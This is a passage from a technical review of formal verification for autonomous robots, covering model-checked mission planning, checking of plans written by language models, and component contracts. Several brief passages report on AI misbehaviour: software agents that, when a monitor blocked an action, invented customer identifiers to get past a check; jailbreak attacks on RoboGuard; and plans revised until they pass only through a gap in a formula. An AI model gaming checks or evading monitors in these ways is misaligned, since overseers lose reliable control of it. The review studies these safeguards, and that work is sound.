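*TAMAA*, by Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu, uses UPPAAL to plan missions for autonomous wheel loaders in a case supplied by Volvo Construction Equipment. A loader carries stones from a pile to a primary crusher, collects the crushed stones and takes them to a secondary crusher. It must also recharge when its battery is low.

The user marks obstacles and workplaces on a map. TAMAA divides the map into square cells, excludes every cell that an obstacle touches, and uses the Theta* path-finding algorithm to compute a route and a travel time between each pair of workplaces. It then generates timed automata. One describes the loader's movement, with each journey taking exactly the computed time. A second describes each task's minimum and maximum duration, the places where the loader may do it, and the tasks that must come first. Others act as monitors. For example, the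 battery monitor signals a low battery after a set time, and the loader can no longer move if it doesn't charge before a second limit.

The main query is whether some run finishes every task and empties the pile within N minutes. UPPAAL returns such a run, and TAMAA displays it as a plan. Gu and colleagues call these plans correct and optimal, but task durations are ranges, so a plan may miss its deadline if tasks take longer than they do in that run. The query also doesn't count deliveries, so as printed it would accept a plan to dig until the pile is gone and then unload once, unless the model tracks what is in the bucket.

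With one loader, TAMAA is fast. It found a plan for 30 workplaces and 30 tasks in 0.2 seconds, and for 100 of each in 14 seconds. Gu and colleagues describe the growth in states as exponential, but their figures fit a cubic curve, which is much milder: doubling the workplaces and tasks from 30 to 60 multiplied the states by 7.7. Adding loaders is far more expensive, even with only three workplaces and three tasks:

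| Loaders | States | Time to find a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,661 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 159,632 | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 2,058,132 | 5 hours 36 minutes |
| 5 | Out of memory | None found |

Adding a fourth loader multiplied the number of states by 13 but the time by 10,000, so the number of states can't be the only cause of the slowdown. The computer may have been running short of its 16 GB of memory, since it ran out when Gu and colleagues checked the order of tasks for four loaders.

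TAMAA plans only around fixed obstacles. It assumes that a separate layer of software will avoid people and other machines, including loaders whose planned routes cross. This split keeps the continuous movement of the vehicles out of the planning model. However, a loader that waits two minutes for another to pass falls two minutes behind its plan, and the result about the deadline no longer applies.

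In a later thesis, *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Gu argues that the two layers need to exchange information because checks of collision avoidance can improve the mission plans. Gu also adds reinforcement learning, which improves a program's choices by trial and error, so that TAMAA can handle more vehicles.

*Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) presents MALTA, a toolset that plans missions by exhaustive search or by learning, and tests it on an autonomous quarry. The exhaustive search uses UPPAAL or UPPAAL TIGA, a version for games. It finds a plan whenever the model has one, but can't handle many vehicles. Learning, which uses UPPAAL STRATEGO, handles more vehicles and still produces plans that are correct for the model, but it may miss a plan that exists. Failure to find a plan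 therefore proves that the mission is impossible in the model only if an exhaustive search has run to completion.

To check collision avoidance, Gu either samples runs or replaces the vehicle's continuous motion with a discrete-time over-approximation. The second method allows an exhaustive check, which is impossible in general for the original motion.

### An underwater survey

Bride and colleagues use a model checker to replan during a mission. Their system, GRAVITAS, is for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle that surveys an area by going back and forth across it.

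In the domain description, the vehicle can move to a place if it hasn't been there and has enough energy. Moving changes its position and reduces its energy. Each place it surveys adds to a score, and the energy it uses reduces the score. Returning to the recovery point is worth more than all the surveys together. The model checker PAT then finds a run that reaches the goal with the highest score.

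In the version that allows for a shortage of energy, the goal includes only the most important places. If the vehicle has enough energy to reach those but not to return, PAT will produce a plan that leaves it stranded. An operator who needs the vehicle back should add the recovery point to the goal.

PAT can also check the domain description itself. Bride and colleagues verified that no plan runs into an obstacle, exhausts the battery, or brings the vehicle to the surface near a hostile vessel. However, the obstacle check only compares the vehicle's position with the obstacles in each state, and in the printed model the vehicle jumps from one place to the next, so the check ignores obstacles in between. The printed condition for a move compares the remaining energy with the distance, although the move uses the distance multiplied by the energy needed per metre. If a metre takes more than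 one unit of energy, the vehicle could set off without enough. This is probably only a printing error, because the battery check should have exposed it.

The same method can detect conflicting goals. In one example, the vehicle has to surface to report by satellite but must avoid a hostile ship nearby. PAT found no plan that did both. After Bride and colleagues added an action for moving away from the ship first, PAT found one.

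They measured planning times on a chip of the kind that Australia's defence research organisation fits to its REMUS-100:

| Survey areas | Choosing the order | Also choosing entry and exit points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 3 | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 4 | 0.03 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 0.16 seconds | 291 seconds |

The vehicle cruises at 1.5 metres per second, so it covers about 60 metres in 40 seconds and 436 metres in 291 seconds. Bride and colleagues consider the detailed version feasible only for fewer than three areas. This limit seems too strict, since they aim for less than a minute and their own simulation has three areas.

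In that simulation, the vehicle started with 60,000 units of energy. Because of a strong current, it used 23,284 units to survey the first area instead of the expected 14,400. GRAVITAS raised its estimate of future consumption by 62 percent, found that the vehicle couldn't survey both remaining areas, and kept the more valuable one. Surveying that area took 17,411 units instead of the new estimate of 27,216, and the vehicle reached the recovery point.

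The vehicle got back, but the new plan depended on a poor estimate. GRAVITAS had treated a temporary current as permanent, so it may have dropped an area the vehicle could have surveyed. At the original rate, that second area would have required about 16,800 units, close to the actual figure. Bride and colleagues present this as a successful adaptation with a formal guarantee, but they describe only this run. The guarantee also covers only the sequence of places; a separate, unverified program turned that sequence into a smooth path.

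One suggestion for faster robots is to have an ordinary planner propose a plan and use PAT to check only that plan against the verified description. If the plan fails, the planner must propose another. This is much quicker than searching all plans, but the plan that passes may not be the best one.

### Planning within milliseconds

In their first attempt at planning during driving, researchers at the University of Glasgow used SPIN to plan for a simulated car that overtook others on a busy road. Each check took about 20 milliseconds, but the whole process took about three seconds because the system had to compile a new model for every plan and pass messages between SPIN and the simulator. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 75 metres in that time.

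In *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Miller and colleagues (2023) removed the delay by writing a small model checker into a wheeled robot's own C++ program. The model always has the same 15 states, which represent where the robot could be after a few 90-degree turns and straight drives. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the program marks which final states are safe. The checker then tests the claim that no state is both safe and a valid end to a plan. A counterexample is a path to such a state, so the robot uses it as the plan. Only the marks change, so the program doesn't need recompiling. Two plans took 9.2 and 10.9 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer.

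*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) also required every state on the way to be safe, and reported more trials. It compared the robot with a reactive version that could plan only one step ahead.

| Trial | Reactive robot | Robot with the model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping a dead end, 45 runs each | 3 collisions | No collisions |
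| Roaming an enclosure with a dead end, two five-minute runs each | 6 collisions; 89 and 79 seconds back in the dead end | No collisions; 0 and 12 seconds spent there or avoiding it |

The slowest plan took 21.6 milliseconds, within the researchers' limit of 100. The first trial's difference in collisions could be due to chance. If three of the 90 runs had collisions regardless of the method, all three would fall in the reactive group about one time in eight. The evidence on path length is stronger, since the robot with the model checker took significantly shorter paths out of the dead end.

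These trials show that planning several steps ahead helps, but not that model checking is better than other ways of doing so, because the researchers didn't test any other such planners on the robot. With only 15 states, almost any search would be quick. Deciding which states are safe is harder and depends on the laser data.

The method also assumes that nothing else moves, that the robot turns accurately enough, and that the way it came is still clear. In one run, the robot had to make three successive plans to turn around before it got away from the dead end, and Chandler and colleagues accept that it might get trapped elsewhere. The robot also has no destination. They tried to add one, but the robot estimated its position from its own movements, and the errors in that estimate built up.

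### Ways of writing a mission

People often write missions by hand, and the format affects how much work it takes to check them with a model checker. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) wrote 11 robot missions in each of four formats and asked experts to review their comparison, receiving 29 responses. They mainly studied what each format can express, but their findings also indicate what an engineer would have to add before model checking.

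| Format | What helps a check | What the engineer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | The order of the branches settles which condition comes first | A way to tell a false condition from a failed action |
| State machine | It already consists of states and transitions | A rule for when several conditions hold, or none |
| Hierarchical task network, which breaks tasks into smaller ones | Tasks state their preconditions and effects | The executive's response to events and errors |
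| BPMN, a standard notation for business processes | It has symbols for messages, timers, errors and human tasks | Preconditions and effects |

Behaviour trees can go wrong because a node returns "failure" both when a condition is false and when an action fails. Suppose a drone should land if its battery is low and otherwise fly to the next pylon. A programmer might write one branch that checks for a low battery and lands, and a second that flies on if the first fails. If the battery is low but something blocks the landing, the first branch fails and the drone flies on. Filippone and colleagues recommend also testing the opposite condition, so that the second branch runs only if the battery is not low. A model checker would find the original mistake only if the model allows a landing to fail.

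If the battery is low when an obstacle appears, the state machine format doesn't determine which transition the robot takes. A checker can explore both, which is safe but may raise false alarms if the robot's software always takes the first one listed. An event that matters throughout the mission, such as a low battery, also needs a transition from every state it could affect. One is easy to forget in a large machine, but a checker that can trigger the event in any state will find the omission.

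Hierarchical task networks are well suited to checking finished plans, because an engineer can test each action's preconditions in turn. Proving that no plan exists is harder. Bride and colleagues note that planning with these networks is only semi-decidable, so a search will find a plan if there is one but may run forever if there isn't. Limiting how often a task can repeat avoids this, but the result then covers only plans within that limit.

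BPMN can describe more of a mission involving several robots or people, so a check can include a lost message or a late reply. But the standard has more than 200 kinds of element, and an automatic translation into a checker's language must preserve the meaning of each one it supports.

In all four formats, an action such as "grasp ball" is a single block whose code is elsewhere, so the engineer has to specify how the action can end. If "grasp ball" always succeeds in the model, the check never reaches the part of the mission that deals with a dropped ball.

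## Checking plans written by language models

A language model can turn an instruction such as "take this parcel to the office and give way to people" into a plan without anyone first writing a domain description. A model checker can't check such a planner exhaustively, because the planner accepts any text and can produce different plans from the same instruction, so there is no finite set of plans to search. Engineers therefore check each plan separately, before the robot starts or while it works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models, most of them software agents rather than robots. In 15 of the studies the check comes before execution, and in eight during execution.

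### From an instruction to a counterexample

Suppose a delivery robot receives the parcel instruction. It can move, stop and put the parcel down, and it can sense whether a person is ahead and whether it has reached the office. The language model writes this plan:

```
if person_ahead():
    stop()
while not at_office():
    move()
put_down()
```

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to write plans as short Python programs. A parser then applies fixed rules to turn each program into an automaton, with commands as states and the conditions in "if" and "while" statements as labels on the transitions. In the parcel plan's automaton, once the robot starts to move, it keeps moving until it reaches the office, regardless of the person sensor's reading.

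The rule about people becomes a formula, with X for "at the next step":

□(person → X ¬move)

The checker also needs a model of the world. In this model, a person can appear or leave at any step, and the robot starts away from the office. The checker runs the plan and finds a counterexample. Nobody is ahead at first, so the robot sets off. A person then steps in front of it, and the robot drives on because the plan has it look for people only once.

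The counterexample goes back to the language model, usually in words. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) uses a report template that gives the step that failed, the rule it broke, the cause and a suggested correction. If no safe plan is possible, the language model must abort the task. For the parcel, a good repair moves the test inside the loop:

```
while not at_office():
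    if person_ahead():
        stop()
    else:
        move()
put_down()
```

This plan satisfies the rule, but it no longer guarantees delivery, because somebody could stand in the corridor forever. To prove that the parcel also arrives, an engineer has to assume that the corridor keeps clearing.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) applies the same loop to software agents. It turns a plan written in restricted Python into a state machine and model checks it before any action runs. In one of its examples, the counterexample leads the planner to add a missing approval step.

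### The steps a language model performs

A language model can do most of the work in this pipeline, but its errors don't all have the same effect.

| Step | Who performs it | Does the check expose an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | Language model | Yes, if the plan breaks a rule |
| Turn the plan into an automaton | Parser or language model | Often not, because the check covers a different plan |
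| Turn the rules into formulas | Person or language model | Often not, because the check tests a different rule |
| Describe the world | Person or language model | Often not, because the check can omit real events |
| Repair the plan | Language model | Yes, because the checker examines the new plan too |

A bad plan or repair leads to another attempt, but an error in the automaton, the formulas or the world model can make a valid check irrelevant.

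For example, a translator might read "give way to people" as "the robot may move unless a person is ahead" and write

□((¬person ∧ ¬at office) → X move)

This formula requires the robot to move when the way is clear but doesn't restrict it when somebody is there. The first parcel plan, which drives at people, therefore passes, and so does the repaired one. The planted-fault test described earlier would reveal the mistake, because a plan that ignores people should fail.

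### Correct syntax and correct meaning

Language models can reverse an implication when they translate requirements into temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected 450 formulas. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions. Only 17 percent of the formulas for this requirement were correct. Many of the others had the implication backwards, so they didn't forbid override under those conditions.

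GPT-5.2 did best across all the requirements, with 83 percent of its formulas correct. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 137 errors in total, only two of them in syntax. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system broke the requirement. A program that reads formulas will reject bad syntax immediately, but it can't detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning.

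Accuracy has since improved, at least on instructions for robots. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of instructions. It counted a translation as correct only if a program confirmed that the translation allowed exactly the same runs as the reference formula. The researchers also built a translator small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

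| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 for a robot that visits places and carries objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 built from nested timing patterns | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

These figures aren't upper limits. Each large model had one run, and GPT-6 Astra used its low reasoning setting. The first set also contains typos and inconsistent names, so a few of its reference formulas use names that the translators didn't receive. The second set is harder than most instructions people give robots, because it nests several time conditions inside one another.

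The small translator builds each formula by choosing from fixed options, so every formula is syntactically well formed. But 4.6 percent of its formulas for the mine rover's instructions had the wrong meaning. Even at 97.2 percent accuracy, a robot that receives 50 new instructions a day would get more than one wrong formula a day on average.

A translator can reduce this risk by declining to answer. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), the system translates each formula back into English, compares the result with the original instruction, and tests whether repeated translations agree. It uses these checks to accept the formula or abstain, with a bound on the rate of wrong formulas. The robot could then ask its user about any instruction on which the system abstained. But if an instruction is ambiguous, a translator can misread it the same way every time, and the formula may still look right when translated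 back into English.

### GPT-5 and NuSMV

In the parcel example, a parser built the automaton. A language model can also build it, and can write the formula and the world model. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems with the goal, the actions and a proposed plan described in English. The language model wrote a NuSMV model of the plan and its world, and a formula requiring the plan to reach the goal eventually. NuSMV then checked the model against the formula. For comparison, the researchers also asked the language models directly whether each plan was valid.

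| Method | Accuracy on plans with an answer | Plans without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.4% | None |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.6% | None |

The missing answers came from formal models that NuSMV couldn't read. If the missing answers count as wrong, GPT-5 with NuSMV was right on about 89 percent of the plans. Asking GPT-5 directly was more accurate and took a third of the time.

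Ramani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results show the value of formal verification, because a direct answer from a language model carries no guarantee. This argument is weak here because NuSMV's guarantee covers only the model that GPT-5 wrote, and the researchers found that some of those models passed without fully reflecting the plan. GPT-5 also supplied everything that NuSMV checked, so if it misread an action's precondition, the check would contain the same mistake. The formal route does produce a model and a formula, which are useful if a person inspects them.

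The study used a simplified benchmark, with one example in each prompt and no robots. It mainly shows that adding a model checker doesn't automatically improve on a strong language model. The checker is more useful when the rules and the world model come from a source other than the language model.

### A learned estimate of the checker's answer

In RepV, Yang and colleagues used a parser for the plans and wrote the formulas by hand. They wanted to check plans against new rules in plain English without writing a formula for each rule.

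RepV first prompts a language model to judge whether a plan follows a rule and explain why. A small neural network then uses the plan and explanation to predict whether the model checker NuSMV would give the same answer. If the network predicts a different answer, RepV reverses the language model's answer. The researchers trained the network on 400 plans already checked with NuSMV and used another 400 to estimate how likely a prediction is to be correct.

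In one case, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1 percent chance that the plan complied, and NuSMV confirmed that it did.

Yang and colleagues used RepV to check 40 plans against five rules for each of four robots. It agreed with NuSMV at least 95 percent of the time for a simulated car and a wheeled robot that shared its commands. For a legged robot and a drone, it agreed at least 90 percent of the time, which means up to 20 wrong answers in 200 checks per robot. GPT-4.1-nano, the language model used for comparison, did worse, but it is very small, so a stronger model might do as well as RepV.

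RepV's "probabilistic guarantee" is a statistical estimate rather than a proof. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. RepV's estimate relies on new plans resembling the 400 used to calibrate it. Those plans were all for driving, so the estimate has less support for the legged robot and the drone.

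The estimate is also slower. NuSMV took less than 0.1 seconds per plan, while RepV took 2.5 seconds on average because it queries a language model. If a rule already has a formula, there is little reason to use the estimate instead of the checker. The estimate could help with a new rule that nobody has had time to formalise, provided a wrong answer isn't dangerous.

The network also learns any errors in the formulas behind its training data. The pedestrian formula is printed without brackets, as G pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity, where G means "always". By the usual convention, "always" applies only to "pedestrian", so the formula restricts the robot only if a pedestrian is present at every step. The researchers may well have used brackets in the actual check, but if they ran the formula as printed, RepV learned to imitate a much weaker rule than the English one.

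### Intervening before the robot acts

A language model may find a valid plan and then lose it by reasoning further. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking plans while the model is still reasoning. When the model produces a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has it write out the plan so far. A plan validator tests this plan against a description of the actions, the goal and any safety rules. If the plan is valid, the system stops the reasoning and uses it. If the plan breaks a rule, the system reports the failed step and the reason to the model. After repeated failures, the system prompts the model for a new plan.

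Other systems check actions during execution. *SAGE* (2026) tests each action against a symbolic model of the environment and edits the plan locally when something goes wrong. SAGE and the methods that rewrote the whole plan recovered from every failure the researchers deliberately introduced, but SAGE needed 2.4 to 3.1 times fewer calls to a language model.

*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), covers several systems of this kind. One of them, RoboGuard, uses a trusted language model to translate safety rules into temporal logic for the robot's surroundings, then constructs a controller that reconciles the plan with those rules. When its developers tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out fell from over 92 percent to below 3 percent.

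RoboGuard did less well in a later benchmark. It reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 81 to 31 percent, but attacks that rely on conceptual deception still succeeded 94 percent of the time. The benchmark and the earlier test used different models and attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They do show that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail, even when the system uses temporal logic.

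DroneServer enforces a much simpler rule, that a drone must not cross a fixed boundary. In 110 simulated trials designed to break it, the language model refused 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62, so no drone left the permitted area. This kind of rule is easy to enforce because the server can compare a position with the boundary without interpreting the instruction.

LEASH uses a separate decision model, rather than a formal check, to review the task, each action and certain risky movements such as pouring. In simulation it reduced the rate of harm from 11.2 percent to zero with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, and from 61.2 to 12.7 percent with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. These results are good empirical evidence that LEASH reduces harm, but they don't prove that it will block the next unsafe action.

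### Blocking actions without losing the task

Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of software agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past a check.

That study used two fairly small open-weight models on customer-service tasks, so its figures don't transfer to robots. Other results suggest that performance depends heavily on what happens after an action is blocked. Agent-C, also in the review, makes the language model choose a permitted action instead of only stopping the forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and its task score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. With LEASH, all four planners tested completed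 a larger share of tasks safely.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) proposes dropping only the unsafe part when an instruction mixes safe and unsafe requests. A robot told to deliver a parcel and then wedge a fire door open would only deliver the parcel. This works only if the parts are independent. A robot that skips "open the valve" but still starts the pump may create a new hazard, so the checker has to examine the shortened plan as well.

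### Long plans and wrong observations

Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and they doubt that exhaustive checking will work for tasks with hundreds. Length alone shouldn't be a serious obstacle, though, because a plan without branches has only one sequence of commands, and a static checker in the same review handled workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. State explosion is more likely when a plan has many branches and many facts in the world model can change at any time. A robot that chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last one has no complete plan to check in advance.

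The review also rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as very low, its lowest grade, usually because they depend on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

As with the agents in earlier sections, a plan that passes a correct check can still fail if the robot's observations are wrong. Li and colleagues give the same warning about programs written by language models. In the parcel example, suppose `person_ahead()` returns a camera result that is half a second old. At one metre per second, the robot can drive half a metre towards somebody while following the repaired plan exactly.

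A plan may also use a command in a way that contradicts the command's description. In the list of drone commands for RepV, `attitude_limit` returns true while the drone is *within* its height limit. The printed plan stops the drone when the command returns true, as if the drone were too high. With the listed meaning, the drone would stop as soon as it began to climb, but it would still obey the maximum-height rule. Yang and colleagues report that the real drone flew its square, so the printed plan or the description probably differs from what they used.

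### Where the trust goes

Checking only the output is useful because the check doesn't depend on how the plan was produced. Even if the language model is unreliable or someone has manipulated it, the checker will reject any plan that breaks the formula in the world model. Engineers can also replace the language model without repeating any work on the rules. The machine-checked code proofs described earlier rely on the same idea.

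The objection is that this requires trusting the translator and the world model instead. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, which constructs a plan directly from a translated formula. The plan is correct relative to the formula, the objects its words refer to, and the modelled actions. Xu and colleagues' guarantee likewise does not cover mistakes in the task description, perception or physical execution.

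Repeated repair makes a gap in the formula a worse problem, because a language model that revises its plan until the check passes may end up with a plan that passes only because of the gap. Li and colleagues describe a similar effect with learned judges. Training a robot's policy against one such judge raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it handled the wrong object by 10.9 points.

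The objection is much stronger for new instructions than for standing rules. An engineer can write "stay inside this boundary" once, test the formula with faulty plans and reuse it for every mission, so checking the output reduces how much anyone has to trust the language model. The goal of each new instruction needs its own translation, and even the best results in Schön and colleagues' tests leave between 3 and 26 percent of formulas wrong. Before the robot acts on a new instruction, it should show its user how it has interpreted the goal, preferably with an example of a run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

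## Verifying perception, motion and hardware by other means

AJPF can prove that if an agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop, an example Dennis uses in the keynote *Verifying autonomous systems*. The proof covers only the step from belief to attempt, so other methods have to show that the belief is true and that the attempt works.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a delivery robot uses a camera and a neural network to detect obstacles. The agent's decision is only one step between an obstacle appearing and the robot braking.

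| Link | What the agent's proof takes for granted | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes an image | The image is recent and shows the obstacle | Hardware tests, and a check on each image's age |
| The network detects the obstacle | It misses nothing | Error rates measured on labelled images |
| Software turns the detection into a belief | Its threshold is right | A proof about the code, or tests on both sides of the threshold |
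| The agent orders a stop | Nothing, as AJPF checks this link | AJPF |
| Middleware carries the order | The order arrives in time | Timing analysis, for example with UPPAAL |
| The controller applies the brakes | The robot slows down as calculated | A proof about its motion, and trials on real floors |
| The brakes work | No part fails | Failure rates of the parts, combined in a fault tree |

A fault tree is a diagram of how failures of parts can combine into a failure of the whole. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers have linked fault trees to probabilistic model checking, for example to analyse the reliability of railway infrastructure.

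AJPF produces a proof, while testing the network produces an error rate. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, the brakes fail once in 100,000 stops, and everything else is proved correct, the robot fails to stop for at most 1.01 obstacles in 1,000. Almost all of these failures come from the network, so more work on the agent wouldn't reduce them.

### Contracts between components

Engineers can extend the assume-guarantee reasoning used for the rescue robots to the components of a single robot. They give each component a contract, which states its assumption and its guarantee. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, write a contract as

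A(input) → ◇G(output)

where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. For components in a row, each guarantee must imply the next component's assumption. If they all do, the first assumption implies that the last guarantee eventually holds.

The stopping robot might have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | An obstacle at least 30 cm tall is within 5 metres | It reports the obstacle within 0.2 seconds |
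| Agent | It receives a report | It orders a stop within 0.1 seconds |
| Brakes | They receive the order at 2 metres per second or less | The robot stops within 1 metre |

The robot travels up to 0.6 metres before it starts to brake, so it stops within 1.6 metres. But the brakes' contract assumes a speed limit that neither of the other contracts guarantees. The engineer has to add a component that enforces the limit, or make the limit an assumption of the whole result. The result also doesn't cover a box 20 cm tall, which the robot could hit without any component breaking its contract.

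The rules that Luckcuck and colleagues use would show only that the robot eventually stops, not that it meets the deadlines in this example. They expect engineers to add exact times later. Their rule for a component with several inputs also assumes that an output stays valid once a component has produced it. That is risky for a message such as "path clear", which can be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

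### An inspection rover with two possible agents

Luckcuck and colleagues tried contracts on a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They grouped its software into four components and chose a different method for each.

| Component | Main guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs exactly one estimated position | The researchers read the code |
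| Navigation | It reports arrival when the estimated position matches the ordered one | 47 simulated runs |
| Radiation sensor | It labels readings below 120 green, from 120 orange and from 250 red | A hand proof about a short program that represents the component |
| Agent | It inspects each waypoint and returns to the entrance after an orange or red label | AJPF, run on the Gwendolen program |

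They then showed by hand that the guarantees of navigation and the radiation sensor imply the agent's assumption. This was easy, because the agent assumes only that the label is red, orange or green. A broken sensor that always reported green would also satisfy it. Localisation could likewise report the wrong position, as long as it reported only one. So the contracts are too weak to show that the rover leaves when radiation is high.

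The navigation tests are less reassuring than the researchers suggest. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average and 43 cm away in the worst run. They had set a tolerance of 25 cm along each axis and concluded that the component met its contract. But a rover within that tolerance can be at most about 35 cm from its goal, so at least one run exceeded it. (They also print a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible with this range. They probably meant 4 cm.)

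Two guarantees in the agent's published contract can conflict. At a waypoint that the rover hasn't inspected, one requires the agent to order an inspection. If the label is orange or red, the other requires it to order a return to the entrance. The agent outputs one order at a time, so it can't do both. The properties checked with AJPF avoid the conflict by requiring an inspection only when there is no danger, so AJPF proved something different from the contract that the researchers used to join the components. They acknowledge that they have no formal link between the contracts and the checks. Such a link could expose this kind of mismatch.

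They also wrote the agent in Dafny to show that one component can replace another. Dafny's verifier automatically proved the Dafny version of the guarantees. The Dafny agent returns a list of orders, which can contain both "inspect" and "return". The proved conditions don't determine which comes first, which matters if the waypoint is dangerous. The Gwendolen agent can run on the robot as it is, but a programmer would have to rewrite the Dafny agent by hand, and the proof wouldn't cover mistakes in the rewriting.

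Finally, the researchers generated a runtime monitor from each contract. Over 30 runs, the monitors caused negligible delay. They check guarantees but not assumptions, because most of a component's assumptions are guarantees of the components before it. Assumptions about the outside world, such as how well a sensor works in dust, therefore go unchecked, and no other component's contract covers them.

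### Joining a platoon

In a vehicle platoon, several vehicles automatically follow a lead vehicle that a person drives. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies how vehicles join and leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle requests permission from the leader's agent. The leader instructs the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back, waits until the gap is open, and then sends its agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually, after which automatic speed and steering control take over.

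The researchers wrote the agents in Gwendolen and checked a follower's program with AJPF, which took about 12 hours. Because AJPF was too slow for the whole platoon and couldn't handle deadlines, they used UPPAAL to check a platoon with a leader and three followers, reducing each agent to the messages and commands it exchanges. Those checks took less than three seconds.

Two of the results fit together like this:

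- **AJPF:** a vehicle doesn't start to change lane unless it believes it has the leader's agreement.
- **UPPAAL:** if a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, the gap is open.

Together they imply that a vehicle changes lane only when there is a gap, provided that it never believes it has an agreement that the leader didn't send. Kamali and colleagues give the first result in two forms, a stronger one with "unless" and a weaker one saying that a vehicle that never receives an agreement never changes lane. The combined argument works only with the stronger form, because a vehicle that changed lane and received its agreement ten seconds later would satisfy the weaker one.

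A theorem in the paper justifies combining the two sets of results under three conditions. The AJPF check must allow everything the real vehicles and radio can do. The simplified agents in UPPAAL must have the same timing behaviour as the real ones. No property may mix beliefs with deadlines, as in "within five seconds the vehicle believes it has permission".

The second condition has the least support. Kamali and colleagues built the UPPAAL agents by hand, then checked the Gwendolen program against formulas describing those agents' behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents match the program, but only for the behaviour the formulas describe. Dennis says in the keynote that the simplified agents leave out some edge cases, such as an agreement message that nobody requested. If such a message made a real agent miss a deadline, the UPPAAL check wouldn't show it.

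UPPAAL also showed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. These limits depend on engineers' estimates of how long each manoeuvre takes, but the printed estimates don't match the limits. Leaving consists of one spacing change, which takes 5 to 15 seconds, and one lane change, which takes 15 to 25. Together they take 20 to 40 seconds, so the model probably used other values.

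The verified agent has no procedures for delayed messages. Kamali and colleagues wanted the agent to keep the platoon safe during short delays and dissolve it after lasting ones, but AJPF couldn't verify any property once they added those procedures. This is a serious gap, because a driver would most need the agent to decide well when communication is failing. The researchers also left verification of the speed and steering controllers to control theory.

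*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about road space. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the space it needs to operate safely, and can make a claim on space in another lane. If the vehicle decides the lane change is safe, its claim becomes a reservation.

### Modelling a neural network by its errors

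For the stopping robot, the detector is the hardest part to verify. Nobody can write a formula for "this image contains an obstacle", and exact analysis works only for neural networks of modest size. Researchers therefore measure how often a network is wrong and put the error rates into a probabilistic model.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed a taxiing system that uses TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. For each true position and heading, the researchers counted how often the network gave each estimate on a set of images and turned the counts into probabilities. They combined these probabilities with models of the controller and the aircraft's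 movement to form a Markov chain. They then used PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line.

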